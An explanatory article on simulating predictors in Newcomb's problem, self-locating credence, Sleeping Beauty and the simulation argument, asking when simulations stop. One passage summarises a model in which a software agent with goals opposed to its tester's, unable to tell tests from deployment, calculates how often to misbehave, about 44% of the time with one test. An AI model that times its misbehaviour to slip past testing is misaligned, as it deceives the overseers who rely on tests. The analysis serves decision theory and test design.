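# Short-lived simulations that stop at or just after an agent's decision

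## What is a simulation that stops at a decision?

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. The transparent one holds $1,000, and the opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing), and keeps the contents. A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all this, but not the forecast.

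A predictor can forecast an agent's choice by running a working copy of the agent's mind, presenting the copy with the two boxes, and seeing what it takes. The predictor then has its answer and can shut the simulation down. If the copy was conscious, someone deliberated, chose, and ceased to exist at or just after the choice. An agent who knows that the predictor works this way may wonder, while still deciding, whether they are the copy. Decision theory and the theory of self-locating belief study what the agent should believe and do in that position. The theory of self-locating belief deals with what people should think about who, where and when they are.

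### Why the two decision theories disagree

In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 39.0% chose both boxes in Newcomb's problem and 31.2% chose one. The split largely follows two theories of rational choice.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) calculates the expected payoffs, where R is the probability that the predictor is right. An agent who takes one box can expect R × $1,000,000, and an agent who takes both can expect $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000. If the predictor is right nine times in ten, one-boxing gives $900,000 and two-boxing gives $101,000. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff whenever R is above 0.5005, which is only slightly better than a coin toss.

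Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected effects. The predictor has already either filled the opaque box or left it empty, and nothing the agent does now can change that. Let p be the agent's confidence that the million is there. One-boxing then has an expected payoff of p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing has an expected payoff $1,000 higher, whatever the value of p and however accurate the predictor is. Nozick imagined a friend who sits on the far side of the boxes and can see into the opaque one. Whatever is in it, the friend would want the agent to take both boxes.

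The causal argument depends on the predictor acting before the agent deliberates. Neal makes this order a condition of the problem and requires that the agent have ample time to think once the boxes are ready, because earlier thinking might influence the prediction. If the predictor simulates the agent, that order still holds for the person who collects the money, but the agent can no longer be sure of being that person rather than the simulation.

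### The simulation as a timeline

A predictor could make fairly good forecasts without simulating anyone, by using records of how different sorts of people have chosen. Neal thinks one should take both boxes against such a predictor. He argues that statistics about groups can't give near-perfect accuracy, say 0.9999, because some people's choices will depend on whether a particular memory happens to surface, or on whether their pencil lead breaks in the middle of a calculation. To be that accurate, the predictor would have to simulate the agent's thoughts in detail, and the room as well, since the room affects the thoughts.

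The forecast then goes like this:

1. The predictor scans the agent's brain and body, and takes a record of the room in which the agent will choose.
2. The predictor runs a simulation of the agent in that room, faster than real time.
3. The simulated agent deliberates and chooses, and the predictor reads off the choice.
4. The predictor stops the run.
5. The predictor puts the million in the opaque box or leaves the box empty.
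6. The real agent walks into the room, deliberates, chooses and receives the payoff.

Neal suggests that if the computer is too slow for step 2, the predictor could slow time down for the real agent, for example with a strong gravitational field. He admits this is utterly impractical, but current physics allows it. The run only has to finish before the agent in step 6 begins to deliberate.

The real chooser is the agent in step 6, and the simulated chooser is the agent in step 3. Both go through a decision window, the stretch of experience in which they consider the boxes and decide. The simulation then ends at a stopping point set by the predictor, which might be the first movement of a hand towards a box or the last act that the chooser cannot take back. The real chooser's experience after that moment, including opening the box and travelling home, is the continuation. The simulated chooser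 has little or no continuation.

The simulated decision window runs inside a computer before the predictor sets the contents of the opaque box, and the real one takes place in a room afterwards. The choosers can't tell which window they are in, because each sees the same two boxes, remembers the same life and goes through the same arguments. Both believe that the contents of the opaque box are already fixed, but this is true only for the real chooser. If you are deliberating in front of the boxes, you could therefore be either chooser. This matters to the choice because the simulated chooser's act determines what goes into the real box. On certain further assumptions, that is enough to make even a causal decision theorist take only the opaque box.

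This step depends on two assumptions. The first is that the simulation is conscious. Neal bases this on functionalism, the view that a mind consists in what its parts do, not what they are made of, so a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person thinking is itself someone thinking. Someone who rejects functionalism can hold that the simulation is a "zombie" that behaves like a person but experiences nothing. Neal points out that you would then know you are the real chooser, because you know you are not a zombie. The second assumption is that neither chooser can tell, by introspection or by looking around, which of the two they are. Pinching yourself doesn't help, because the simulated chooser does the same and feels the same.

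The argument doesn't need an exact copy. Quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown quantum state without disturbing it, so a perfect duplicate of a human being is impossible. Neal's guess, which he calls only somewhat informed, is that a predictor could in principle measure a brain well enough to create a conscious being much like the original, though for some people the copy would quite often choose differently. A program on an ordinary digital computer can be copied exactly, because digital computers are designed to allow it. The rest of the discussion keeps both assumptions and takes the simulation to be good enough that the two choosers nearly always choose alike.

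### Where the argument came from

The idea of predicting someone by running a copy is older than the idea that you might be the copy. David Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, called simulation the predictive process "par excellence". To find out whether he would take his thousand, he wrote, "make a replica of me, put my replica in a replica of my predicament", and watch what it does. He allowed this process to take place before, during or after his own choice. Lewis wanted to show that two prisoners who reason alike stand to each other as agent and predictor, and he did not discuss what it would be like to be the replica. Neal finds this omission strange and says it has happened several times in the literature on Newcomb's problem, with writers describing a detailed simulation of the agent's thoughts without any sign of having noticed that the agent could be inside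 it.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson published the argument in November 2005 in a blog post, *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, rather than in a journal article. He had previously thought the problem incoherent, and his solution starts by defining "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour. Suppose that while pondering the boxes you remember a counsellor at a summer camp who once scolded you over some hidden candy bars. You add up the letters in "Camp Kirkville", "Andrew" and "candy bar", get 27, and take one box because 27 is odd. To predict that, a predictor must have known about the camp, the counsellor and the candy, and that they would come to mind. Since you could base the choice on any detail of your life, a predictor who can reliably forecast it could forecast anything else about you.

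Aaronson called the task "you-complete", a play on "NP-complete". Computer scientists call a problem NP-complete if it is so general that a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for a large class of problems. By his definition, a predictor who can solve a you-complete problem has created another copy of you, and you cannot tell whether you are the original or the copy in the predictor's computer.

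Readers immediately objected that the predictor only has to forecast one choice, so simulating a small part of the brain might be enough. Aaronson answered that the chooser decides which part is relevant. He also narrowed his claim, saying that the second copy has to exist "at least at the specific moment when you're making the choice". The argument doesn't require the copy to keep existing afterward.

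Aaronson repeated the reasoning in a university lecture, *PHYS771 Lecture 18*, but agreed with a student that a limited set of data would usually be enough for a good prediction. He had once written a simple program that guessed which of two keys a person would press next. It was right 70 to 80% of the time for most people, and he could not beat it himself even though he knew how it worked. That program was clearly not a copy of its users. So the you-completeness argument applies at best to predictors that are almost never wrong, and even then it depends heavily on how "you" is defined. The puzzle about brief simulations doesn't need this argument, because it requires only that the agent knows, or has good reason to believe, that this predictor works by simulating the agent.

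Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, reached the same conclusion by a simpler argument. He warns against accepting a fantastic premise and then reasoning as though the rest of the world were still ordinary. He argues that the only plausible way to build a near-perfect predictor of human choices is to measure brains and simulate them, even though such a predictor sounds only slightly better than the predictions everybody makes every day. A functionalist must then accept that the simulation is another conscious being. If you are the simulated chooser, Nozick's friend behind the boxes may not exist. If the friend does exist and understands the situation, the friend will advise you to take one box.

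Neal notes in a footnote that he had written a paper on the idea about twenty years earlier, which the journal *Mind* rejected. He credits Aaronson and a blogger known as "Count Iblis", who wrote about it in December 2005, with finding it independently. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, cite Neal and Aaronson among the sources of a small literature, and ask how far the idea extends to other problems in which an agent's choice is evidence of something it does not cause.

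The early stop came into this literature as an afterthought, in readers' questions about a lecture Aaronson had posted online. One reader asked what the simulated you would find on opening the box. Another, Chris Granade, who had written up the lecture notes, asked why the predictor would not simply terminate the simulation before then, and whether that would "get us back to anthropic reasoning", meaning reasoning about one's own place among all observers. Aaronson, in *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18*, replied that it made no difference to his solution. Perhaps the million is there, perhaps it isn't, or perhaps "the simulated you simply vanishes right after it makes a decision". This didn't matter to him because he assumed that the simulated chooser cares only about what the real chooser gets. The stop has had little more attention since. Neal writes in 2026 that a simulated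 chooser's existence will "presumably be terminated soon after" the decision, then moves on to the payoffs.

### Self-locating credence and Sleeping Beauty

A longer answer to Granade's question starts with an agent that knows the whole timeline, down to the make of the computer, but doesn't know which of the two choosers it is. It couldn't work this out from any further fact about the world at large. A degree of belief about such a matter is called a self-locating credence. Philosophers often model these credences with centred worlds, each of which is a possible world with a marked position in it. Neal traces the notion to another paper that Lewis published in 1979, so Lewis published both the replica and a way to ask "which one am I?" in the same year.

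With one simulated and one real chooser, Neal gives each position a credence of 1/2. If the predictor runs three simulations and goes by the majority, the chance of being the real chooser drops to 1/4. These credences are harder to assign when the agent does not know how many simulations there are. The standard test case for this is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which the philosopher Adam Elga described in 2000.

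Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday and later send her back to sleep. If the coin landed Tails, they give her a drug that erases her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. If it landed Heads, they let her sleep through Tuesday. Either way, they wake her on Wednesday and immediately tell her that the experiment is over. Beauty knows the plan, but when she wakes on Monday or Tuesday, she cannot tell which day it is. How confident should she be then that the coin landed Heads?

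Halfers answer 1/2, because Beauty was sure on Sunday that she would wake at least once, so waking gives her no evidence about the coin. Thirders answer 1/3, because over many repetitions only a third of her awakenings would follow Heads. Neal, a thirder, supports this answer with a bet offered to Beauty at every awakening before Wednesday, in which she wins $2 on Tails and loses $3 on Heads. If her credence in Heads is 1/2, she expects to lose 50 cents per bet and declines, but if it is 1/3, she expects to gain about 33 cents and accepts. Accepting is the better policy, since she wins $4 over two bets on Tails and loses $3 on a single bet on Heads. A halfer can reply that the bet is offered twice on Tails, so the odds at which betting is profitable need not match what Beauty should believe.

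Each answer generalises to a rule. Halfing keeps the earlier credence in each possible world and divides it evenly among the positions one might occupy there. Thirding gives every such position the full credence of its world, then scales all the credences down so that they add up to 1.

Cooper and colleagues apply this to Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right only 75% of the time. The predictor tosses a coin. On Heads, the predictor randomly fills the opaque box or leaves it empty, without simulating anybody. On Tails, the predictor simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulated agent takes one box. There is one chooser on Heads and two on Tails, just as Beauty wakes once or twice. A halfer splits the 1/2 for Tails between the two choosers and gets a credence of 1/4 in being the simulated one. A thirder counts three equally weighted positions and gets 1/3. When a simulation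 is certain, both rules give 1/2.

Two broader principles from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work on anthropic reasoning underlie these rules. Both can be applied either to whole observers or to observer-moments, which are short stretches of a single observer's experience. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), one should reason as if one were a random draw from all the observers, or observer-moments, in some reference class, such as all human beings or all waking moments. The self-indication assumption (SIA) adds that one should favour a hypothesis in proportion to how many observers in one's situation would exist if it were true.

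Neal gives the arithmetic for comparing two hypotheses that start out equally likely. Let n be the number of observer-moments that match your present evidence if a hypothesis is true, and N the number in the reference class. Under SSA alone, you weight each hypothesis by n/N. When you add SIA, N cancels and the weight is n. If the reference class is Beauty's awakenings before Wednesday, SSA alone gives Heads a weight of 1/1 and Tails a weight of 2/2, which makes her a halfer. With SIA the weights are 1 and 2, which makes her a thirder.

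If the Wednesday awakening is also in the reference class, N rises by one under both Heads and Tails, but n stays the same because Beauty knows that it isn't Wednesday. Under SSA alone, the weights become 1/2 for Heads and 2/3 for Tails, and her credence in Heads falls to 3/7. The Wednesday awakening comes after everything she is wondering about, yet it changes her answer just because she counts it among the moments she might have been in. With SIA, her credence stays at 1/3.

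Neal sees this sort of dependence as a reason to distrust SSA on its own, since the choice of a reference class reflects no belief about the facts. SSA alone also leads to the Doomsday Argument. Being roughly the 60 billionth human is less surprising if there will only ever be a few hundred billion of us, so one should expect extinction sooner than the ordinary evidence suggests. SIA cancels that conclusion but has an implausible consequence of its own. Given two equally plausible cosmologies, one with ten trillion intelligent species and the other with ten, a believer in SIA should be a trillion times more confident in the first before making any astronomical observations. Neither principle is generally accepted.

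### Three questions to keep apart

Whether simulations stop early depends on what the people running them want to learn, what resources a longer run would take, and whether they have any use for the simulated agent after it has chosen. An agent might settle this from general knowledge about predictors, without having any view on the Sleeping Beauty problem.

Suppose that the predictor always stops the simulation when the agent's hand first moves. An agent who is still deliberating learns nothing about whether it is simulated from the fact that it still exists, because the simulated agent and the real one both get that far. An agent who has opened the box and is counting the money has passed the stopping point, which is evidence that it is not simulated. The strength of that evidence depends on how sure the agent can be about where the simulation stops, and on whether other simulations run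 for longer.

Knowing exactly when every simulation ends doesn't settle which moments you should expect to occupy, because that also depends on what you count. Suppose the decision window lasts ten minutes, the simulated chooser has nothing after it, and the real chooser lives for another forty years. If you count choosers, each gets half of your credence. Counting only the moments inside the decision window gives the same answer. If you count every moment from the start of the window onwards, almost all of them belong to the real chooser, but in almost none of them is anyone still looking at two boxes and trying to decide.

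## Why would a predictor stop the simulation once the choice is made?

A predictor in Newcomb's problem has to settle one thing, whether to put the million in the opaque box, and needs one fact about the agent to do so. The case for an early stop starts from this:

1. The predictor runs the simulation to find out whether the agent will take one box or two.
2. The simulated chooser's choice answers that question.
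3. Nothing later in the run can change the answer.
4. Every further minute of simulated life uses computing power, and holds up the forecast if the predictor waits for it.
5. A predictor who wants nothing else from the run therefore does best to stop it at the choice.

Writers who mention the stop, including Neal, tend to take this reasoning for granted. The post *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives a little more detail. After deciding, the simulated chooser finds that the boxes are "full of static or something" and ceases to exist when the predictor ends the run.

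Static is a reasonable guess for what the simulated chooser would see on opening the opaque box. At that point the predictor hasn't yet decided what the real box will hold, so there are no correct contents to simulate. It could invent some, but that would be extra work for no useful information.

Step 4 combines two considerations, time and resources. Suppose the real chooser will have ten hours to think, and the walk to the room with the boxes takes five minutes. To finish during the walk, the simulation has to run at least 120 times faster than real time, and at that speed each extra simulated hour takes another 30 seconds. This deadline gives the predictor a reason to act on the choice promptly, but once the real boxes are ready, it can leave the simulation running for as long as it likes. The reason to stop the simulation therefore has to be the resources it would use by continuing.

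Simulating the agent probably takes much more work soon after the choice. In Neal's scenario the rooms are sealed off from the outside world, so the predictor only has to simulate a person and their immediate surroundings. A simulated chooser who walks out with the money needs a street, a bank and a family to talk to. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a similar jump for software agents. Alice and Bob each want to give to a charity if the other does, so each hands a program to a third party, Cecile, who simulates the programs' interaction and then donates the amounts they settle on. The programs take in a list of numbers and return a number, so Cecile can easily make the simulated rounds look exactly like the real one. If the programs had to pay from their owners' bank accounts, she would have to build convincing replicas of the online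 banking systems.

Stopping at the choice also frees computing power, which the predictor can use to run more simulations and go with the majority. If each run matches the real choice 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, the majority of three runs matches it 97.2% of the time. Continuing a run past the choice doesn't improve the forecast. The predictor might even stop a run before the choice. If two of the three simulated choosers have already taken one box, the third can't change the majority, so the predictor could stop it while it is still deliberating.

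### Where the run could stop

"At the choice" could mean several different moments.

| Stopping point | What the predictor knows by then | What the run leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Settled intention | Which option the chooser means to take | Whether the chooser will reconsider |
| First movement | Which box the chooser reaches for first | Whether the hand will turn back, or go on to the other box |
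| Last irrevocable act | The choice | How the chooser reacts to the result |
| Opening the box | The choice, and the reaction to whatever the simulated box holds | What the chooser does afterwards |
| Fixed time limit | The option that stands when time runs out | What the chooser would have done with longer to think |

The earliest stopping point may come before the chooser is aware of having decided. Neal mentions the philosopher Peter Slezak's proposal to build a predictor from EEG recordings of brain activity, which can reportedly reveal a decision 350 to 400 milliseconds before the person is conscious of it. Neal calls this ridiculous as a version of Newcomb's problem, because it leaves less than half a second between the prediction and the choice. But a predictor that simulates the whole brain could look for the same signal and stop the simulation before the simulated chooser knows what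 it has chosen.

A simulation that stops at an intention can miss the final choice, because people change their minds. Neal discusses an extreme case, the Newcomb insurance problem, which he takes from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. The agent picks one box or two, for smaller sums, and then, before opening anything, bets on whether the predictor was right. An agent who plans to bet that the predictor was wrong can get stuck. Leaning towards two boxes is evidence that the predictor forecast two, which makes one box look better, and leaning towards one box has the opposite effect. Neal imagines giving this agent a button that switches a display between "1" and "2", and a timer that makes the displayed number final at a moment the agent can't foresee. He argues that the agent will keep pressing the button, so the final choice is in effect random. To learn that choice, a predictor would have to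 run the simulation until the timer went off, because the first press reveals almost nothing about it.

It is safer to stop the simulation at an irrevocable act, but the two options may not become irrevocable at the same time. Taking both boxes completes the choice, while someone who has picked up only the opaque box could still come back for the other one until they leave the room, unless the rules say otherwise. A cautious predictor would therefore have to simulate one-boxers a little longer than two-boxers.

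In *Newcomb Variant*, a puzzle by the pseudonymous forum writer lsusr (2023), the simulation stops when you open the second of two boxes. An infallible predictor considers what you would do if you opened the first box and found $100. If you would go on to open the second box, the predictor leaves both empty. If you wouldn't, it puts $100 in each. You open the first box and find $100. lsusr says you should not open the second. An agent who would open it never finds $100 in the real room, so if you do open it, you must be in the simulation. Opening it then ends the simulation and kills you. Opening the first box is safe, because the predictor still needs to see what you do next.

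One commenter objected that a simulated chooser is about to be terminated whatever it does. That is true if the information argument is right, because the predictor also learns the choice when the chooser declines the second box. The predictor may just have to wait a while to be sure that the chooser won't go back for it.

Another commenter proposed opening the second box only if the New York Yankees won that day's baseball game. A third replied that this works only if the predictor is willing to simulate the game. The chooser can therefore affect how long the simulation must run and how much of the world it must include, and an impatient predictor would need a time limit. An agent might also try to exploit a simulation that stops too early, for instance by reaching for one box and deciding afterwards, so the predictor has another reason to wait until the choice is final.

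### Why a predictor might let it run on

Some predictors want to observe more than one choice. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) models a tester who simulates a software agent, possibly several times in a row, and deploys it only if it behaves well every time. If the agent behaves badly in a simulation, the game ends and the agent gets nothing. In a simple example, an agent whose goals conflict with the tester's gets 10 for behaving badly after deployment and 1 for behaving well.

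Suppose the agent can't tell a test from the real thing and behaves well with probability *p* each time. With one test, its average payoff is *p*(10 − 9*p*), which is highest when *p* is 5/9, so the agent does best to misbehave 44% of the time. With *k* tests, the best value of *p* is 10*k*/(9*k* + 9), which reaches 1 with nine tests. This tester therefore has good reason to keep testing for as long as the agent behaves, because a single answer isn't enough. But the agent wouldn't experience the later tests as a continuation, because it doesn't remember the earlier ones.

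A simulation can leave out later stages of the real agent's life. In Newcomb insurance, the predictor forecasts only the choice of boxes, so it doesn't need to simulate the chooser's bet. Neal lets the simulation continue through the bet "as a convenience", and notes that the simulated chooser could plan both stages in advance even if the simulation ended before the second.

A predictor may also fail to recognise the moment of decision, because it could copy every neuron in a brain without knowing which pattern of activity is a settled intention. It could still watch the agent's hands and the boxes. Waiting for the visible choice would delay the stop by seconds or minutes, and a predictor that set a generous time limit instead might delay it by hours.

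If computing is almost free, the argument is much weaker. The predictor then has little reason to stop the run and no particular reason to continue it, so what happens may depend on how somebody wrote the program. In the pseudocode that Kovarik and colleagues give for their simulated games, each round collects the agents' actions, adds them to a record and returns the record. The program contains nothing for the agents to do afterwards, so somebody would have to write more code to continue the simulation. A simulation of a brain in a room, by contrast, keeps computing the next moment until something halts it, and a careless predictor might leave it running overnight.

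The predictor might also think it wrong to end a conscious being. A commenter on lsusr's puzzle jokingly asked whether killing the simulated chooser didn't have "extremely negative utility". But a predictor with this concern could avoid killing the chooser without keeping the simulation running. It could forecast from statistics instead and accept more errors, or it could halt the simulation and keep the data. If it lets the simulated chooser live on, it must either build a world for it or tell it that its home and family are somewhere it can't go. Such scruples would probably do more to make conscious simulations rarer than to make them longer.

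### Stopping, pausing and deleting

A predictor can halt a simulation without destroying it. The computer can store the chooser's last state and resume from there a year later, and the chooser would notice no gap. If the predictor deletes the stored state, it can't resume the simulation. It could still start again from the original scan, but the chooser in the new run would face the decision with no memory of having made it before.

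The information argument supports halting the run, but has little bearing on whether to delete it. Storing a state takes far fewer resources than running it, and a predictor might want to keep one, for example to find out later why a forecast went wrong. For the simulated chooser, a permanent pause is no different from deletion, because no experience follows either. But if the predictor has a fair chance of resuming the run, the chooser's experience has a fair chance of continuing, even though the simulation stopped at the choice. In a later essay, *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), Aaronson asks whether you should expect to "wake up" as one of your backup copies or as a simulation run by Newcomb's predictor, and a halted simulation in storage fits both descriptions.

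Another reply to lsusr is that stopping a simulation doesn't affect the simulated agent. On this view, the agent exists as an abstract computation whether or not any machine runs it, so its thoughts continue. This argument seems too strong, because if a mind is a computation, it would also imply that nobody dies when their brain stops working.

### People, programs and flesh-and-blood replicas

When the predictor should stop also depends on how well it can copy the agent. Neal points out that if the agent is a program that deliberates in an artificial environment with no outside input, the predictor can run an exact duplicate on a faster machine and get a perfect forecast. A copy of a human would contain small errors that would tend to grow over the run, so an hour after the choice, the simulated person may be having quite different thoughts from the real one. A human simulation would therefore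 become less and less useful for predicting later behaviour, while a simulation of a program would stay accurate until the real program received input from outside.

It is also less clear that stopping the run ends anyone's experience if the simulation is an exact duplicate. Neal asks whether a program and its duplicate, running on two computers in identical environments, are two conscious beings or one. He asks those who answer two whether a single computer that does every calculation twice to catch hardware errors also contains two, and those who answer one whether a barely visible change of colour in one environment would make them two. He leaves the question open. If there is only one being, its life continues in the real program after the duplicate is halted.

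A predictor could use a physical replica instead of a computer simulation. Lewis thought that a flesh-and-blood duplicate of himself, copied atom for atom, would be a good sort of replica. Such a duplicate couldn't be sped up or switched off, and it would go on living after the choice unless the predictor killed it. Killing it would save no computing power, and the moral objection would be much stronger than for ending a computer simulation, so there is little reason to expect the predictor to stop early.

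### How much confidence the argument supports

Nobody has built a predictor that simulates people, so the case for early stopping depends on what such a predictor would have reason to do. The case is fairly strong for the predictor in the standard story. That predictor wants a single fact about a human being, simulating the person takes a lot of computing power, and the predictor would have to simulate much more of the world once the person left the room. An agent facing that predictor should think it likely that a simulated run would end before the simulated chooser got home. The agent has much less reason to expect the run to end in the same second as the choice, because the predictor may be waiting for the choice to become final or using a rough time limit.

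The presumption that a predictor will stop the simulation once the choice is made weakens if computing takes few resources or the predictor is interested in later behaviour, and it nearly disappears if the replica is biological. An agent who doesn't know which kind of predictor it faces should divide its credence among these cases.

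## Are simulations in general likely to be short?

Few people expect to meet a predictor with two boxes, but someone who has never heard of one could still be living in a simulation whose makers and purpose they don't know. If most simulations are short, that person has some reason to expect their simulation to end early, even on a day when they make no important choice.

The best-known argument that we might be in a simulation is in Bostrom (2003), *Are you living in a computer simulation?*. He argues that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilisations at our level fail to gain the enormous computing power that physics seems to allow, almost none of those that gain it want to simulate people like their ancestors, or almost everyone with experiences like ours is simulated. Let *P* be the fraction of civilisations that gain this power, *I* the fraction of those that are interested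 in running such simulations, and *N* the average number that each interested civilisation runs. If each simulation contains as many people as the history it copies, the simulated fraction of all people is *PIN*/(*PIN* + 1). For example, if one civilisation in a thousand gains this power, one in a hundred of those is interested, and each interested one runs a million simulations, then *PIN* is 10 and about 91% of people are simulated. Someone who knew this, and had no evidence about which group they belonged to, should be 91% confident of being in a simulation. Bostrom doesn't claim to know the real numbers, and suggests giving roughly equal credence to the three possibilities.

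This formula counts people regardless of how long they exist, so a person who exists for ten minutes adds as much to the count as one who exists for eighty years. Bostrom has in mind simulations that cover the whole mental history of humankind, but the arithmetic would be the same if every simulated life lasted only a few hours. He also mentions that simulators might skip parts of people's lives and give them false memories of what they missed. Any case for short simulations therefore needs further premises about the resources simulations require and what people want from them.

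### What a fixed budget buys

Bostrom estimates that simulating all of human history would take between 10³³ and 10³⁶ operations. He assumes 100 billion people who live 50 years each, with brains that take between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second to simulate, and he expects the brains to use most of the computing power. On the same figures, the computing power for one complete history would be enough for 250 quadrillion ten-minute simulations of a single person. If simulators used even a tiny part of their computing power for such short simulations, these would be far more common than complete histories.

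Pieri (2021), in *The Simplicity Assumption and Some Implications of the Simulation Argument*, proposes as a general rule that the more computation a simulation takes, the fewer copies of it there will be. Simulators who have weak computers, or who are themselves inside a simulation, can run only simulations that take little computation. A scientist who needs many repetitions will choose the simplest version that still contains whatever they are studying. Pieri compares simple simulations to old Atari games, which people can play on very weak devices and even inside other video games, and which researchers use to train learning algorithms. He thinks people have started these games far more often than any recent game.

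The computation a simulation needs grows at least in proportion to how much matter it models in detail and how long it runs. For a given setting, shorter runs should therefore be more common, down to a minimum. Pieri puts the minimum at the time it takes for something interesting to happen, such as the control of fire or the first journey between planets. The simulators then record the result, shut the simulation down and start again. If they are waiting for a civilisation to reach a milestone, this "short" run could last thousands of years.

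A simulation can save computation by being small rather than short. Someone with limited computing power could simulate one village for a century instead of the whole Earth for an afternoon. Pieri mostly draws conclusions about size, such as that humanity will probably never travel between the stars, because a simulation with hundreds of detailed stars would need at least a hundred times as much computation as one confined to the solar system. So the argument about computation is good evidence that simulations use it sparingly, but whether they do so by being short depends on their makers' purposes.

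### Stopping when the work is done

In *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019), Turchin, Batin and colleagues classify possible simulations by features such as their purpose, their size, the computing power they need and the type of maker. They allow for durations from a fraction of a second to trillions of years. They expect a simulation to end as soon as it has served its purpose, because every maker has limited computing power. They add that the makers might also lose interest or run out of memory for the results.

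They expect several purposes to account for most runs:

- Some makers would study how a self-improving AI first arises. There could be trillions of these runs, because the makers might want every potentially hostile AI to doubt whether its world is real.
- Others would simulate many civilisations to estimate how common aliens are, and how often civilisations destroy themselves.
- A future AI might try to bring back the dead by simulating the past, perhaps only once.
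- Simulations might also serve as entertainment, as most films and games do now.

Turchin and colleagues conclude that most simulations must end after they have modelled either the arrival of self-improving AI or a catastrophe that comes first. They make an exception for resurrection simulations, since the people brought back are supposed to go on living. Their time frame for the rest is "hundreds of years or less from now". "Short" here means centuries, counted from the present, so a simulation that began with the first farmers and stopped in the year 2200 would qualify. Their argument gives no reason to expect a simulation to end within seconds of a particular person's choice.

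They do ask whether someone could be in a simulation that lasts a single observer-moment, since that would take so little computation. They answer only that the simulation can't be too simple, because it must support consciousness and the tasks a person usually does. This requirement limits how simple the simulation can be more than it limits how short it can be.

Simulators might also end a simulation because its inhabitants start running their own. Greene (2018), in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, points out that the original computer has to do the computing for every simulation nested inside the first. If this nesting continues without limit, the program never finishes. Programmers today usually stop and restart such a program, because that is simpler and safer than changing it while it runs. Simulators could instead change the simulated world so that its computers didn't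 work, but that would spoil the results if they wanted to know how history would really have gone.

Greene thinks research of that kind is at least as likely a purpose as entertainment, and it would need many more runs. A historian who wants to know what caused the First World War has to run many simulations with different starting conditions and look for trends, while someone who wants to watch the war needs only one. A research run would also lose its value if its inhabitants found out that they were simulated and changed their behaviour as a result, so Greene warns against physics experiments designed to detect a simulation. The events he expects to trigger a shutdown, like those in the typology, are turning points for a whole civilisation. Bostrom (2025) adds in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* that simulators could end a civilisation that used too much computing power without ending the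 individuals in it.

One of Greene's examples is much closer to Newcomb's problem. Margaret, a computer scientist, has just finished writing a program that will run millions of simulations of her own past. Each takes a few seconds to run but feels like normal life from the inside. To prevent nesting, the program ends any simulation in which the simulated Margaret decides to run the program. If the simulated Margaret decides not to run it, she lives out a natural lifespan. Margaret must now decide whether to run the program. Greene gives running it a value of 1 if she is the real Margaret and −1 if she is simulated. Not running it has a value of 0 either way.

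If Margaret decides to run the program, the real Margaret has probably decided the same, for the same reasons. Millions of simulated Margarets then exist, and she is almost certainly one of them and about to be shut down, so EDT recommends against running it. It is hard to get a stable recommendation from CDT. When Margaret is confident that she won't run the program, she can infer that the real Margaret won't either, so there are no simulations and running it would be safe. As she becomes more inclined to run it, she becomes more confident that she is simulated and that running it would kill her. Greene thinks she should not run the program, and should have believed all along that she was real.

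In this example, the simulation stops only if the agent makes a certain choice, so the end can be predictable without being common. The time a run takes is also separate from the time its inhabitants experience, so a maker in a great hurry can still simulate a whole life. Bostrom calculates that a computer with the mass of a planet could simulate all of human history in one second using less than a millionth of its processing power.

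### Important decisions

Simulators may care much more about some moments than others, and run those moments many times without simulating everything around them. In one thought experiment, a superintelligent oracle honestly predicts what people will observe. Humanity's alien neighbours are demanding territory, so the government asks the oracle how likely the president is to approve of the decision ten years later if humanity fights, and how likely if it gives in.

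The oracle reasons that the decision could shape the future of a large part of the universe, so other civilisations have a motive to influence it. They can do this by running many simulations of an oracle facing the same question, and making sure that giving in turns out well in all of them. Simulating one planet takes little computing power compared with what is at stake, and simulating only the oracle and the messages it receives takes even less. The oracle can't tell whether it is in one of these simulations, but it concludes that it probably is, and predicts that the president will be pleased with giving in. If the oracle is not in a simulation, humanity gives up territory because of a reward that exists only in simulations.

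A farmer on the border objects that nobody would simulate his life in such detail just to influence an oracle. The oracle agrees that this would be a good argument if the farmer existed beyond the one sentence it has just heard. Both are reasoning sensibly. A simulation of the oracle needs almost no detail about the farmer, so the farmer's own experience is evidence that he isn't in one, but the oracle doesn't have that evidence.

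This is the clearest case for simulations that last about as long as a decision, but even these may continue past the choice. The oracle predicts what people will see ten years later, so it has no reason to change its answer unless it expects the simulators to provide something for people to see by then. The simulators could skip most of the ten years, but they can't switch everything off as soon as the oracle answers.

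A person thinking about simulations could reason in a similar way. Suppose that simulators divide their computing power equally between simulations of the whole Earth and simulations of one person at a time, and that both kinds yield the same amount of experience for the same computing power. Suppose also that people spend a millionth of their time thinking about simulations in the whole-Earth simulations, but a hundredth in the one-person simulations, because the simulators want to know what young civilisations make of the idea. Anyone who is thinking about simulations should then consider it 10,000 times more likely that they are in a one-person simulation than in a whole-Earth one. These odds change when the person starts doing something else. The simulators may have copied the person from a larger simulation just to run this train of thought, and may stop the copy when it ends.

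The same reasoning could apply to fame. Bostrom suggests that if simulators run partial simulations of the people who interest them most, a disproportionate share of human observer-moments belongs to high-profile people, who then have an extra reason to think they are simulated. He calls the epistemology of this "murky". In *How To Live In A Simulation*, Hanson (2001) had already advised people who might be simulated to expect to take part in pivotal events and to live more for today. *How the simulation argument dampens future fanaticism* uses short simulations to compare benefits in the near and far future.

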